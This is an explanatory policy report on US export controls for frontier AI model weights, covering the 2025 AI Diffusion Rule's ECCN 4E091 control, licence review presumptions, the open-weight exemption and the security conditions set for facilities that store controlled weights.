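# Export licensing of frontier AI model weights and the role of developer security

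## How export licensing works and why model weights are hard to control

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular foreign recipient for a particular use. Governments require licences for weapons and for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, such as infrared cameras, encryption software and advanced computer chips. The United States has twice tried to require export licences for frontier AI models, the most capable systems available at a given time. A January 2025 rule, which the government never enforced, put the weights of the largest closed models on the control list under the code ECCN 4E091. A June 2026 letter ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences for two named models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to produce useful output, but officials designed the licensing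 system mostly around physical goods.

### The law, the list and the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs export licensing and gives the President the power to control exports, which the Commerce Department exercises through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The act directs BIS to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential at the expense of US security. But it also directs BIS to preserve American technological leadership, which a control can damage if it causes American firms to lose foreign customers. BIS cited both aims in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the control on model weights.

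BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *Part 734*, which sets their scope, the EAR cover every item in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from controlled American technology. These items are "subject to the EAR", but whether exporting one requires a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

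To answer the first two questions, an exporter checks the Commerce Control List. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from about 2024, puts the number of items on the list at more than 3,000. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Some exports of listed items may qualify for a license exception, a standing permission to export without a license if stated conditions are met. The EAR generally do not cover published information and software, so a developer who posts weights for anyone to download normally does not need a license. BIS kept to that practice in 2025 and applied its new control only to closed-weight models, whose weights have not been published.

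The EAR also restrict exports based on the user and the use, whatever the item. Exporters need a licence to send specified items to companies and individuals on BIS's Entity List. "Catch-all" rules also require a licence when the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that an item will help make, for example, missiles or biological weapons.

Under these user and use controls, BIS can also require a licence without adding an item to the control list, by sending a company an is-informed letter. The letter tells the company that stated transactions now require a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use or user. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts that BIS sent such a letter to the chip designer Nvidia on 26 August 2022 about certain chips bound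 for China and Russia, on the ground that military users might obtain them. BIS issued a general rule on AI chips on 7 October.

An is-informed letter is faster than a list entry, but it binds only the company that receives it. A list entry sets a technical threshold that every company can check itself against. With a letter, a competitor with a similar product may face no restriction and may not know why the first company does. Some in Congress want to limit the practice. According to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026), the bill would require the government to enforce is-informed letters publicly or end them within 60 days.

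### Four kinds of transaction

The EAR regulate more than shipments across the American border. A Texas manufacturer that ships an infrared camera to a firm in Germany makes an *export*. An engineer who emails the camera's controlled design file there also makes an export, since BIS counts any transmission out of the country. If the German firm then sells the camera to a buyer in Turkey, it makes a *reexport*, and American law still applies. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as when the German firm sells the camera to another German firm or moves it from roof inspections to a military drone.

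The *deemed export* is the least intuitive of the four, because nothing leaves the United States. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, a research organisation's guidance page, gives the example of transferring infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the US, which the law may treat as a transfer to China. Showing someone a drawing or explaining it aloud can also count as an export. The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines the destination country, so BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* treats an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain as British, even on a visit to the United States.

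The deemed-export rule could matter a great deal to AI laboratories because they employ many foreign researchers. But it covers only "technology" and source code, not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. Weights don't fit any of these categories well (people cannot read them as they read source code, and no compiler produced them). The rule can apply to weights only if BIS classifies them as technology or source code, and in 2025 it classified them as technology.

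In one case, whether an export has happened depends on the sender's own security. Under BIS's definitions, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end, to a federal standard or an equally effective one, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store it in Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. A company could therefore keep an encrypted backup of controlled weights on a server in Ireland without a licence. Running the model there may not qualify, because the server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to use them.

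### From application to decision

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS. Under *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers licence processing, officials examine the item and its end use, consider the reliability of each party to the transaction, and review any available intelligence. They may also order a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is and whether it can be trusted. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

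These general criteria include no separate test of how well the exporter secures what it keeps. This hardly matters for chips, where the usual concern is what happens after the sale, but the exporter's security might be the most important factor in an application to export a closed model, because the weights can be stolen from the developer's own computers before any export.

BIS leads the review, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may examine any application. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a longer list that includes missile technology and terrorism. BIS sets the timetable as follows:

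| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS approves, signals denial, returns the application or refers it to the other departments | 9 days |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 days |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 days |
| A dissenting department appeals to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 days |
| That committee decides by majority vote | 11 days |
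| A dissenting department appeals to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary | 5 days |
| The board decides by majority vote | 11 days |
| A dissenting department appeals to the President | 5 days |

The stages add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. A department that recommends denial has to give reasons and cite their basis in statute and regulation. If a department misses its 30-day deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4822*, a section of ECRA, the Operating Committee may settle disputes about "emerging or foundational technology" by majority vote instead of leaving them to its chair, a variation that might one day affect AI.

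Applications can take much longer than 90 days because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, negotiates conditions or waits for a pre-licence check. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the think tank CSIS, American firms report that reviews are taking longer on average and that it is harder to see where an application stands. The sponsors of a bipartisan bill announced by House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats describe the backlog as historic. The bill would direct BIS to decide within 90 days and would order an audit of the review process.

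If BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the applicant a letter giving the legal basis, as much of its reasoning as national security and foreign policy allow, and any changes that would make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. If BIS approves the application, the licence covers only the items, parties and uses in the application, often with further conditions, and BIS may revoke it without notice.

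### Where the reviewers start

The EAR attach a review policy to each kind of transaction, which sets the answer officials start from when they review an application. The wording of these policies suggests who has to persuade whom, although they are not formal burdens of proof like those in a courtroom.

The mildest review policy is a *presumption of approval*, under which an official who wants to refuse a license has to find a reason. BIS adopted it in the AI Diffusion Rule for advanced chips going to the listed destinations, which were the United States and 18 partners that BIS considered low-risk.

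Under *case-by-case review*, BIS presumes neither approval nor denial. It uses this policy for certain foreign-made telecoms items bound for particular companies on the Entity List, if the items can support only networks older than 5G. In practice the applicant still has to supply most of the facts, because it knows the customer.

BIS applies a *presumption of denial* to other applications involving those companies, which means it will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives sufficient reason to grant it. The AI Diffusion Rule set the same policy for advanced chips going to Macau or Country Group D:5, and for companies headquartered there, wherever they operate.

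The strictest review policy is a *policy of denial*. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions License Application Review Policy* (2022) applied it to control-list items for Russia and Belarus, with some exceptions. An applicant's best hope is to show that an exception covers the transaction, because arguments about the merits of the sale are unlikely to succeed.

The difference between a presumption of denial and a policy of denial is unclear. In December 2023 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that nobody had clearly defined a presumption of denial and that each department applied its own subjective standard, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. He wanted the phrase to mean refusal in essentially every case, which would make it almost the same as a policy of denial. A milder bill in the U.S. Congress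 would have Commerce publish the standards and factors that officers should consider under the presumption.

A developer applying for a license would naturally cite good security as a reason to overcome a presumption of denial. But without a definition or published factors, it cannot know whether all four departments would count security, or whether security would be enough.

### What is different about weights

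As BIS explained when it introduced the weights control, a developer first designs the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The outputs are largely meaningless until the model is trained. Training runs large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights, which make the results of some operations count for more than others. Architectures are often public, or a competitor can reconstruct them, but reproducing the weights of a leading model means training a new model on a large cluster of advanced chips.

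Buyers also evade chip controls, and BIS pointed to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. But a chip can be in only one place at a time, so an inspector can visit a data centre after delivery and count the chips there. Regulators can also limit how many chips a buyer receives. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let most foreign buyers outside Country Group D:5 and Macau receive a limited amount of computing power each year without a licence, on the reasoning that small amounts posed no significant security risk. Regulators cannot limit model weights in this way, because a single copy contains the whole model. Inspection is also less useful for weights, because finding a copy where the licence says it should be does not show whether there is another copy elsewhere.

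Theft is a concern because, as BIS observed, malicious actors who have taken weights can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Revoking a licence stops later shipments but does not retrieve weights already sent. A thief still needs chips to run the model, which limits what some thieves could do with it, but running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

Whoever holds the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. Some safeguards are filters on the developer's servers that check requests and answers, so they do not apply to a copy of the model run elsewhere. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse some requests. That training remains in the copy, but the new holder can weaken it with further training, and the developer cannot notice this and cut off access.

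Using a hosted model from abroad does not export its weights. A customer in Brazil who types a question into a chatbot running in Virginia receives an answer, and the weights stay in Virginia. If the developer copies the model to a data centre in Japan to serve customers there faster, it does export the weights, even though it keeps control of them and customers see only answers. BIS built the AI Diffusion Rule on this distinction. The rule controlled where weights were stored and put no new restrictions on access through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software call a model.

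### Weight security and access safeguards

"Security" can mean two things when officials assess an AI developer. *Weight security* means protecting the weights against theft or unauthorised copying. It includes encryption, limits on which employees can reach the files, and monitoring for large transfers out of the network. *Access safeguards* stop users of a hosted model from getting dangerous help from it, using measures such as trained refusals, filters, and checks on who the customers are.

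A developer can be good at protecting its weights from theft and bad at preventing misuse of its hosted model, or the reverse. One laboratory might keep its weights where no foreign intelligence service could reach them and still sell access to a model that any customer can persuade to help with a cyberattack. Another might have a model that is very hard to misuse through its API and an internal network from which a competent intruder could steal the weights within days. Stealing the weights also defeats the protections against misuse, because the thief bypasses the filters. But a user who tricks a hosted model into a forbidden answer does not thereby get its weights, and the developer can often repair the filter afterwards.

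Network audits and simulated break-ins test weight security, while attempts to coax forbidden answers out of the model test access safeguards. A good result for one is poor evidence about the other. In its January 2025 rule, BIS focused on weight security and set conditions for the places where weights would be stored.

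## The January 2025 control on model weights

Those storage conditions applied only to weights on the control list, and most models' weights were not on it. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The rule created ECCN 4E091, which BIS never enforced. The entry's one-line heading covers the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations", but exporters had to read the notes beneath it to find out whether a particular model needed a licence.

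### Counting operations

BIS used "parameters" to mean any values that a model learns in training, so the word is another name for weights. Operations are the individual calculations that training requires. A developer had to count the operations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

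BIS worked through an example of a model with one layer and N parameters. Each item of training data takes 2N operations in the forward pass, which produces an output, and 4N in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Training on D items therefore takes 6ND operations. Larger models are more complicated, but if the formula roughly holds, a model with a trillion parameters crosses the threshold after training on about 17 trillion words or fragments of words.

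A developer might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one, which can pass on much of the large model's ability with little computation. BIS anticipated this, so if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it.

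Suppose a startup trains a model with 3×10^25 operations, half of them on unpublished text generated by a closed model that took 8×10^25 operations to train. The startup's count is at least 1.1×10^26, so its model is on the control list, although the startup paid for less than a third of that computation. The startup might not be able to calculate the total, because companies often keep the training figures for closed models secret.

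### Why operations stood in for capability

BIS was concerned about models' capabilities and chose training computation as a "reasonable proxy" for them. It cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the size of its training dataset and the computation used in training. Researchers disagreed about whether extra parameters or extra data helped more, but BIS found a general consensus that, for a given architecture, more computation goes with better performance. Developers of advanced models also fix a "compute budget" before training starts, so a company could tell in advance whether its model would need a licence.

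The qualifier "for a given architecture" is a weakness because developers keep changing their designs and training methods. BIS acknowledged elsewhere in the rule that the makers of closed models had private techniques for getting more capability from the same computation. Two models trained with 10^26 operations could therefore differ a good deal in capability, and a model just under the threshold could be more dangerous than one just over it. BIS said it would consider other measures as better ones became available.

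BIS chose the threshold of 10^26 operations partly because of what it thought it could still control. It observed that companies already stored models trained with less computation all over the world, and that foreign developers offered such models too, so a licence requirement would have achieved little. BIS wrote that these smaller models had nonetheless "shown concerning capabilities", and government experts expected the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

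### Published weights and models built on them

The entry did not cover published weights. But anyone can download a published model, train it further and keep the result private, so BIS had to decide how much extra training turned an exempt model into a new closed one.

BIS gave two different figures for the allowance. In the preamble, which explains the regulation, BIS set it at 2×10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. In the regulation itself, in the note to ECCN 4E091, BIS set it at 2.5×10^25 or 25 percent. *The Parting Blow*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, uses the larger number, which is right because only the regulation amended the EAR. A company that added 2.2×10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9×10^25 would have crossed the 10^26 threshold. Its model was exempt under the regulation but would have needed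 a licence under the preamble.

The 25 percent was a share of the computation needed to match the best published model in the world, whichever model the company fine-tuned. While that computation was 10^26 operations or less, 25 percent of it was at most 2.5×10^25, so the fixed number applied. If someone had published a model that took 4×10^26 operations to match, the allowance would have risen to 10^26.

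This allowance was generous to small companies, few of which could afford 2.5×10^25 operations of fine-tuning. In practice, a small firm that built a translation or medical product on a published model could have exported the resulting weights without a licence under this entry and without showing BIS anything about its security.

### Closed models behind the best open one

BIS also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best model with published weights. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. The threshold for control could therefore rise without a new rule. If open developers reached 3×10^26 operations, closed models trained with 2×10^26 might no longer be controlled.

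The exemption covered closed models trained with fewer operations than a threshold. To set the threshold, officials had to identify the most capable published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and then estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model. BIS added that this estimate should not fall as methods improved, so that exempt models would stay exempt.

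This test compared amounts of computation and did not measure the closed model's performance, so it could produce odd results in both directions. A laboratory with unusually good private methods might have trained a model that beat every published one while using less computation than the estimate, and the exemption would have covered it. A less skilled laboratory might have used far more computation to train a mediocre model that would have been of little use to a thief, and still needed a licence.

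An exporter could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. BIS conceded in the regulation that these opinions might not exist yet. The exporter could instead ask BIS for a ruling, which ArentFox Schiff recommended to anyone who found self-classification daunting.

### Weights trained abroad

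A control that covered only American weights would have given developers a reason to train their models elsewhere. BIS could address this with a foreign direct product rule, which makes an item produced outside the United States subject to the EAR if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. BIS had long applied such a rule to advanced chips, so a chip made in Taiwan with American technology could fall under American export law.

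In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also extended the EAR to any weights described in ECCN 4E091 that a developer trained outside the United States on controlled chips or servers. The regulation describes the weights as the product of a "plant" and the chips and servers as its "major components". BIS argued that weights trained abroad on American technology posed the same risks as weights trained in the United States. It had found that many foreign developers of advanced models used such chips or intended to.

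A French laboratory that trained a 2×10^26-operation model in Paris on controlled chips would have needed a licence from BIS to send a copy to a bank in Brazil, even if no American company took part and the weights never entered the United States. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled hardware first would not have removed this requirement, because BIS specified that further training did not change the weights' status. A Brazilian developer could have trained and kept such a model at home, but it would have needed an American licence to copy the model to its own server in Chile.

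The rule would not have covered weights trained only on chips outside American jurisdiction. In January 2025, BIS did not consider this a large gap, because it believed advanced chips were necessary to train models above the threshold and knew that many foreign developers relied on American technology. Enforcement looks like the harder problem, because BIS would have had to learn that one foreign company had sent weights to another and then establish which chips had been used to train them.

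### Training models for foreign customers

A foreign company can also rent chips that stay in the United States. When a cloud provider rents its data centre to a customer for a training run, it hands over the finished weights. If the customer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company, nothing has left the country yet, but the subsidiary can send the weights to its parent within minutes.

BIS responded with a new "red flag", an addition to its published list of warning signs that exporters should look into. The red flag applied when a provider helped train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed destinations. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that if the weights went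 abroad without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

The red flag gave the provider a reason for suspicion, which would make it hard to plead ignorance later, but it did not by itself make renting out chips in the United States an export. ArentFox Schiff warned that the guidance could become "a vast expansion" of the EAR into training services sold inside the United States, depending on how the incoming Trump administration treated it. BIS was stricter with chips abroad. Companies in the listed destinations that received advanced chips under the rule's new license exception had to certify that they would not rent them out to train such models for companies based elsewhere, unless BIS authorised it.

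### Why BIS presumed denial

BIS defended its presumption of denial by arguing that a single diversion could do extreme harm and that weights are unusually easy to divert. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation obtaining an advanced model's weights, and with them potentially permanent access to everything the model can do. Because weights are so easy to copy, stopping them from spreading further after even one diversion would be difficult.

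BIS concluded that it had to examine every application to make sure that the end user posed no risk of diversion and had adequate security. It said that a presumption of denial would ensure consistent scrutiny. This does not quite follow, because officials can examine an application just as closely under case-by-case review. A presumption matters when officials are still in doubt after the examination, because they then refuse by default. The argument about harm supports that default. If wrongly refusing a licence loses the exporter a sale, but wrongly granting one puts a dangerous model permanently into the wrong hands, officials should refuse when they are unsure.

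The security in this argument is the end user's. BIS did not discuss how well the developer guarded the original.

### Who faced the presumption

The preamble contradicts itself on the presumption of denial. In the passage just described, BIS wrote that it would apply the presumption to "every license application" for controlled weights. On the next page, it wrote that it would apply the presumption only to unlisted destinations, and that applications for listed destinations would get a presumption of approval.

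The regulation sorted licence applications by where the end user was headquartered, while its preamble sorted them by where the weights were going. Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR required a licence for all destinations worldwide. Section 742.6(b)(14) set a presumption of denial for end users headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, outside the listed destinations. The regulation set no presumption for companies headquartered in the listed destinations, although BIS wrote a presumption of approval for such companies into the same section for advanced chips.

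Law firms interpreted the gap differently. ArentFox Schiff told clients to expect a presumption of approval for listed destinations and for companies based in them, and denial everywhere else. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* based the presumption of denial on where a company is headquartered, as the regulation does. The rule was carelessly drafted in other places too. Its preamble places the presumption in paragraph 742.6(a)(12), which the rule did not add, and the foreign direct product rule for weights refers readers to the review policy for chips.

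Many exporters would not have had to settle the question, because BIS created a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation in an archive of AI policy documents, the exception let exporters send controlled weights without a license to companies based in the listed destinations. The receiving site could be anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, but it had to meet certain security conditions.

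The table below shows the results for a company based in the same group of places as its ultimate parent. The last two columns apply when the exporter cannot use the exception and must request a licence.

| Recipient's headquarters | Where the weights go | License exception AIA | Presumption in section 742.6(b)(14) | Presumption by destination in the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed destination | Listed destination | Available if storage is secure | None stated | Approval |
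| Listed destination | Elsewhere, except Macau and D:5 | Available if storage is secure | None stated | Denial |
| Listed destination | Macau or D:5 | Not available | None stated | Denial |
| Anywhere else | Listed destination | Not available | Denial | Approval |
| Anywhere else | Outside the listed destinations | Not available | Denial | Denial |

A presumption of approval for listed destinations would perversely have favoured companies with weaker security. A company based in Germany with a secure data centre there could use the exception and did not need a licence. The German companies that needed one would mostly have been those whose storage did not meet the security conditions, and under the preamble they would have received a presumption of approval. If officials had followed the regulation instead, they would have started without a presumption and could have asked what was wrong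 with the storage.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list, so a company based in Poland or Portugal faced the same formal presumption as one based in China.

The rule was harder to apply to companies with a headquarters inside the listed destinations and an ultimate parent outside them, or the reverse. Under section 742.6(b)(14), a presumption of denial applied if either the headquarters or the ultimate parent was outside. But as BIS worded the exception, a company could use it if either was inside. A firm based in Munich with a parent in Shanghai seems to meet both conditions. BIS explained in the preamble that such a firm could not use the exception, so an exporter would have been wise to follow the preamble.

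### One model, four recipients

Suppose an American developer trains a closed model with 2×10^26 operations in early 2025. The model is on the control list because it is above the threshold and, according to BIS, no published model was then known to have used more than 10^26 operations. The developer wants to send a copy of the weights to each of four recipients.

A developer can send weights to a German company in Germany under the license exception, without applying to BIS, if the company stores them in a facility that meets the security conditions. Those conditions apply even in the listed destinations. In AGORA's copy of the regulation, the general permission for listed destinations covers chips and related technology, while a separate paragraph covers weights and always requires secure storage. If the German company later wants to pass a copy to a customer in Brazil, that is a reexport,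 which the original permission does not cover, so the company has to go through the rules again.

The exception also covers a US company's data centre in India, because the company is based in the United States and India is outside Country Group D:5. The data centre has to meet the same conditions as the German one. If it belongs to the developer, the exporter and the recipient are the same company, so the developer's ability to export depends on its own security. But the conditions apply to the data centre in India, so the developer could qualify even if it kept the original weights on a badly protected network in California.

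BIS also exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed destinations, whatever the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the developer's permanent staff in San Francisco could therefore handle weights that the developer could not send to a Chinese company.

A developer that wants to send weights to an Indian company in India cannot use the exception, so it has to apply for a licence and overcome a presumption of denial. The presumption applies even if the Indian company's data centre is next door to an American company's and better protected, though the developer could present that protection as a reason to grant the licence, since BIS said it would consider the end user's security.

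BIS would have treated the same Indian company much better as a buyer of chips, reviewing its applications under a presumption of approval until India used up its national allocation for 2025 to 2027. The company could also have applied to become a "validated end user", which BIS approves in advance to receive larger quantities. But even this would not have let it keep the weights in its own Indian data centre. Under the conditions reproduced by AGORA, validated end users could store controlled weights outside the listed destinations only in facilities that companies from those destinations owned or operated. The rule required no licence to use the model through an API, so that was the Indian company's practical option, perhaps with the model running in the American data centre next door.

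**A Chinese company** cannot receive the weights under the exception, and the developer again faces a presumption of denial. Moving the transaction to Singapore or Frankfurt would not help, because the restriction depends on where the company is headquartered. Section 742.6(b)(14) set the same presumption for the Indian company, but officials would surely have been harder to persuade in the Chinese case, since a main purpose of the rule was to keep advanced models out of Country Group D:5. Separate controls on military users might also have applied.

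### Does exempting open weights defeat the control?

The developer's fifth option in this example was to post the weights on the internet. It would then have needed no licence, and the Indian and Chinese companies could both have downloaded them immediately. According to AGORA's copy of the regulation, nothing in the conditions for validated end users prevents "intentional publication of model weights". An obvious objection is that the rule forbids a developer to send the weights to one bank in Mumbai but lets it give them to everyone in the world. Both of BIS's reasons for presuming denial, the harm from one diversion and the ease of copying, apply with more force to publication, which lets terrorists obtain the weights without stealing them.

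BIS replied that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. Small research groups used them to study model safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies used them for products that needed expertise the leading developers lacked, and BIS pointed out that many of the best translation applications had come from such companies. Governments and independent researchers could examine open models for dangers. A closed model was available only to its developer, companies that negotiated with the developer or its partners, and anyone who stole it.

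BIS also argued that the risks were smaller than the objection implied. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, because the open models' developers had used less computation and lacked the closed laboratories' private techniques. If that was true, the control still offered some protection, because a hostile government that could download every open model would still gain something by stealing a closed one.

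This is a reasonable defence of leaving the open models of January 2025 alone, but it gives much weaker support to BIS's exemption, which had no upper limit on training compute. A model trained with 10^27 operations, far beyond anything BIS had assessed, would have been exempt as soon as its developer published it. BIS said only that it would keep monitoring the risks and consider action if they grew, and by then the weights would have been on computers around the world. It also gave no estimate of the benefits or risks it was comparing.

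Developers kept frontier weights unpublished mainly out of commercial interest. Weights are expensive to produce, and BIS noted that developers held the most advanced ones closely. Commercial interest restrains a company that sells access to its model, but not one that wants to undercut a rival by giving a comparable model away. A foreign developer might do this with a government's encouragement. The control would then have covered fewer closed models, because it was designed so that the release of a stronger published model raised the threshold for closed ones.

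The objection is therefore sound against any claim that the rule could permanently keep a given level of capability out of hostile hands. BIS had the more modest aim of having the most advanced models spread in stages, so that officials and developers could learn the risks of each generation and prepare defences before its weights were widely available. The exemption was tolerable as long as open models trailed closed ones by long enough for this preparation, but BIS did not say how long that had to be.

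## What security the January 2025 rule required and how it would have been checked

BIS defined secure storage using three of the 19 numbered guidelines in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR, which it had written mainly for data centres that want to receive advanced chips in bulk. In section 740.27, which created License Exception AIA, BIS applied paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the supplement to any facility that would hold controlled weights under the exception, whether or not it had approved that facility to receive chips. Paragraph 14 covers the building and its network, paragraph 15 the software around the model, and paragraph 18 the staff.

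### When security made a licence unnecessary

Suppose an American developer wants to keep a copy of a controlled model in São Paulo to serve Brazilian customers faster. Whether it needs a licence depends only on whether the data centre meets the requirements in all three paragraphs. If it doesn't, the developer's application would face a presumption of denial under the review policy as described in the preamble, but the regulation itself states no presumption.

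A Brazilian company with an identical data centre would still need a licence, so meeting the security requirements exempted only companies that also passed the headquarters test.

That test makes sense if the main fear is that a recipient will resell the weights or that its government will force it to hand them over. It is less useful against theft, because hackers can break into a German company's network as well as a Brazilian one's. BIS accepted that some risk of theft or diversion remained even with a vetted recipient in an allied country with strong export controls, so it required security measures from the favoured companies too.

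Those measures applied even inside the listed destinations, although parts of the preamble suggest otherwise. One part introduces them as a safeguard for places with "heightened risks of diversion". Another summarizes the exception as one permission for companies in the listed destinations and a second for their facilities elsewhere, without mentioning security measures for either. But according to the regulation and another passage in the preamble, exporters cannot use the exception unless they ensure that the end user has the measures.

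The exception placed no condition on who owned the building. An American developer could apparently have rented space in a Brazilian-owned data centre, if the facility complied and the Brazilian owner did not obtain the weights. Although BIS had vetted validated end users, their conditions restricted who could own or operate the building.

### The building and its network

Paragraph 14 based its requirements on NIST 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for information systems. The data centre had to meet the requirements associated with FedRAMP High, the most demanding of the standard baselines for cloud companies that sell to federal agencies. BIS added nine more controls from the catalogue, including role-based access, a security operations centre, and physical penetration tests, in which hired testers try to get into the building.

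The holder also had to give weights the highest federal rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality concerns theft, integrity means nobody can alter the weights undetected, and availability means authorised users can reach them when needed. The same rating applied to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training", which a thief could use to train a comparable model without taking any weights.

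The physical requirements were unusually specific. BIS allowed no windows in the server core. It required either round-the-clock guard patrols or a system to detect intruders at the perimeter, with a response time of 15 minutes. The building also had to comply with three sections of the Defense Department's construction criteria for facilities that handle classified intelligence.

Part of the paragraph covered chips, because BIS had written it for chip buyers. It required the operator to have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering. These measures would also have helped protect weights, because a government that seized the servers might obtain whatever was stored on them.

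Finally, the operator had to keep a security plan that analysed the threat, the facility's vulnerabilities, and the probability and consequences of an attack. BIS did not specify what result would be acceptable. An operator could have recorded in the plan that a foreign intelligence service was likely to break in and still have met this requirement.

### How quickly weights could leave

Paragraph 15 made other agencies' advice compulsory. The holder had to follow "all best practices" in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet from the National Security Agency, and the recommended actions for each of the cybersecurity goals the sheet refers to, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes. An exporter whose permission depends on following all of this advice has a harder time knowing when it has done enough than an organisation that follows it voluntarily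 and can judge what fits.

BIS set more precise requirements for the weights themselves. The holder had to store them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and determine the rate at which each one needed to send out information to do its job. The holder had to monitor the outgoing flow and prevent it from exceeding that rate.

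If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API, such as one for prompting or fine-tuning the model. The holder also had to secure the API against model extraction attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to recover its weights or build a copy.

BIS gave no worked example, but the minimum output rate needed to release the weights within a given time is their size divided by that time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so releasing the weights in that time requires roughly 127,000 bytes a second, or about one megabit a second. An ordinary 100-megabit-a-second broadband connection could carry the whole file in less than two days.

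A chatbot that sends each user 400 bytes of text a second would reach the threshold with about 320 simultaneous conversations. Any popular service would therefore have needed the narrow API, which most already have. The requirement would have affected internal interfaces more, such as the connections engineers use to copy files between machines.

The six-month figure also depends on how the weights are stored. A thief who first compressed the same trillion parameters to half a byte each could extract them at the threshold rate in about six and a half weeks. The compressed copy might perform slightly worse, but it would still be useful. BIS did not specify whether holders should base the calculation on the original file or the smallest usable copy.

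Almost all the measures in paragraph 15 concern weight security. The holder had to keep logs of how people used its systems, including third-party APIs and fine-tuning, which could help it notice misuse. But the exception did not depend on whether the model refused dangerous requests or whether the company checked who its customers were, so a developer with poor access safeguards could qualify.

### Vetting the staff

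Under paragraph 18, the operator had to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. It also had to run a programme for detecting and managing insider threats, following a guide from CISA.

BIS set stricter terms for anyone who could enter the data centre without an escort. The operator had to check these people against American sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, or for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other organisations headquartered in those places needed additional vetting for continuing ties or obligations.

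These terms depended on a person's employment history, whereas the deemed-export rules depend on citizenship or residency. A Chinese citizen who had worked only for American companies could therefore pass, but an American who had once worked for a Chinese company on the Entity List could not.

The exclusions, as BIS worded them, covered unescorted access to the data centre, which most naturally means physical entry. An engineer who administered the servers remotely would have fallen under the general vetting plan and the insider-threat programme, but perhaps not under the exclusions. This could have been a serious gap, since an administrator can copy weights without entering the building.

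### The copy abroad and the original at home

All of these measures applied to the facility that would receive the weights, so even a developer exporting to its own data centre did not have to protect the original copy at home.

Developers do not always keep that original only in a data centre. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. Such a developer could have built a windowless, guarded facility in Brazil for one copy while a researcher in California carried another on a laptop, and a thief would have had no reason to attack the better-protected copy.

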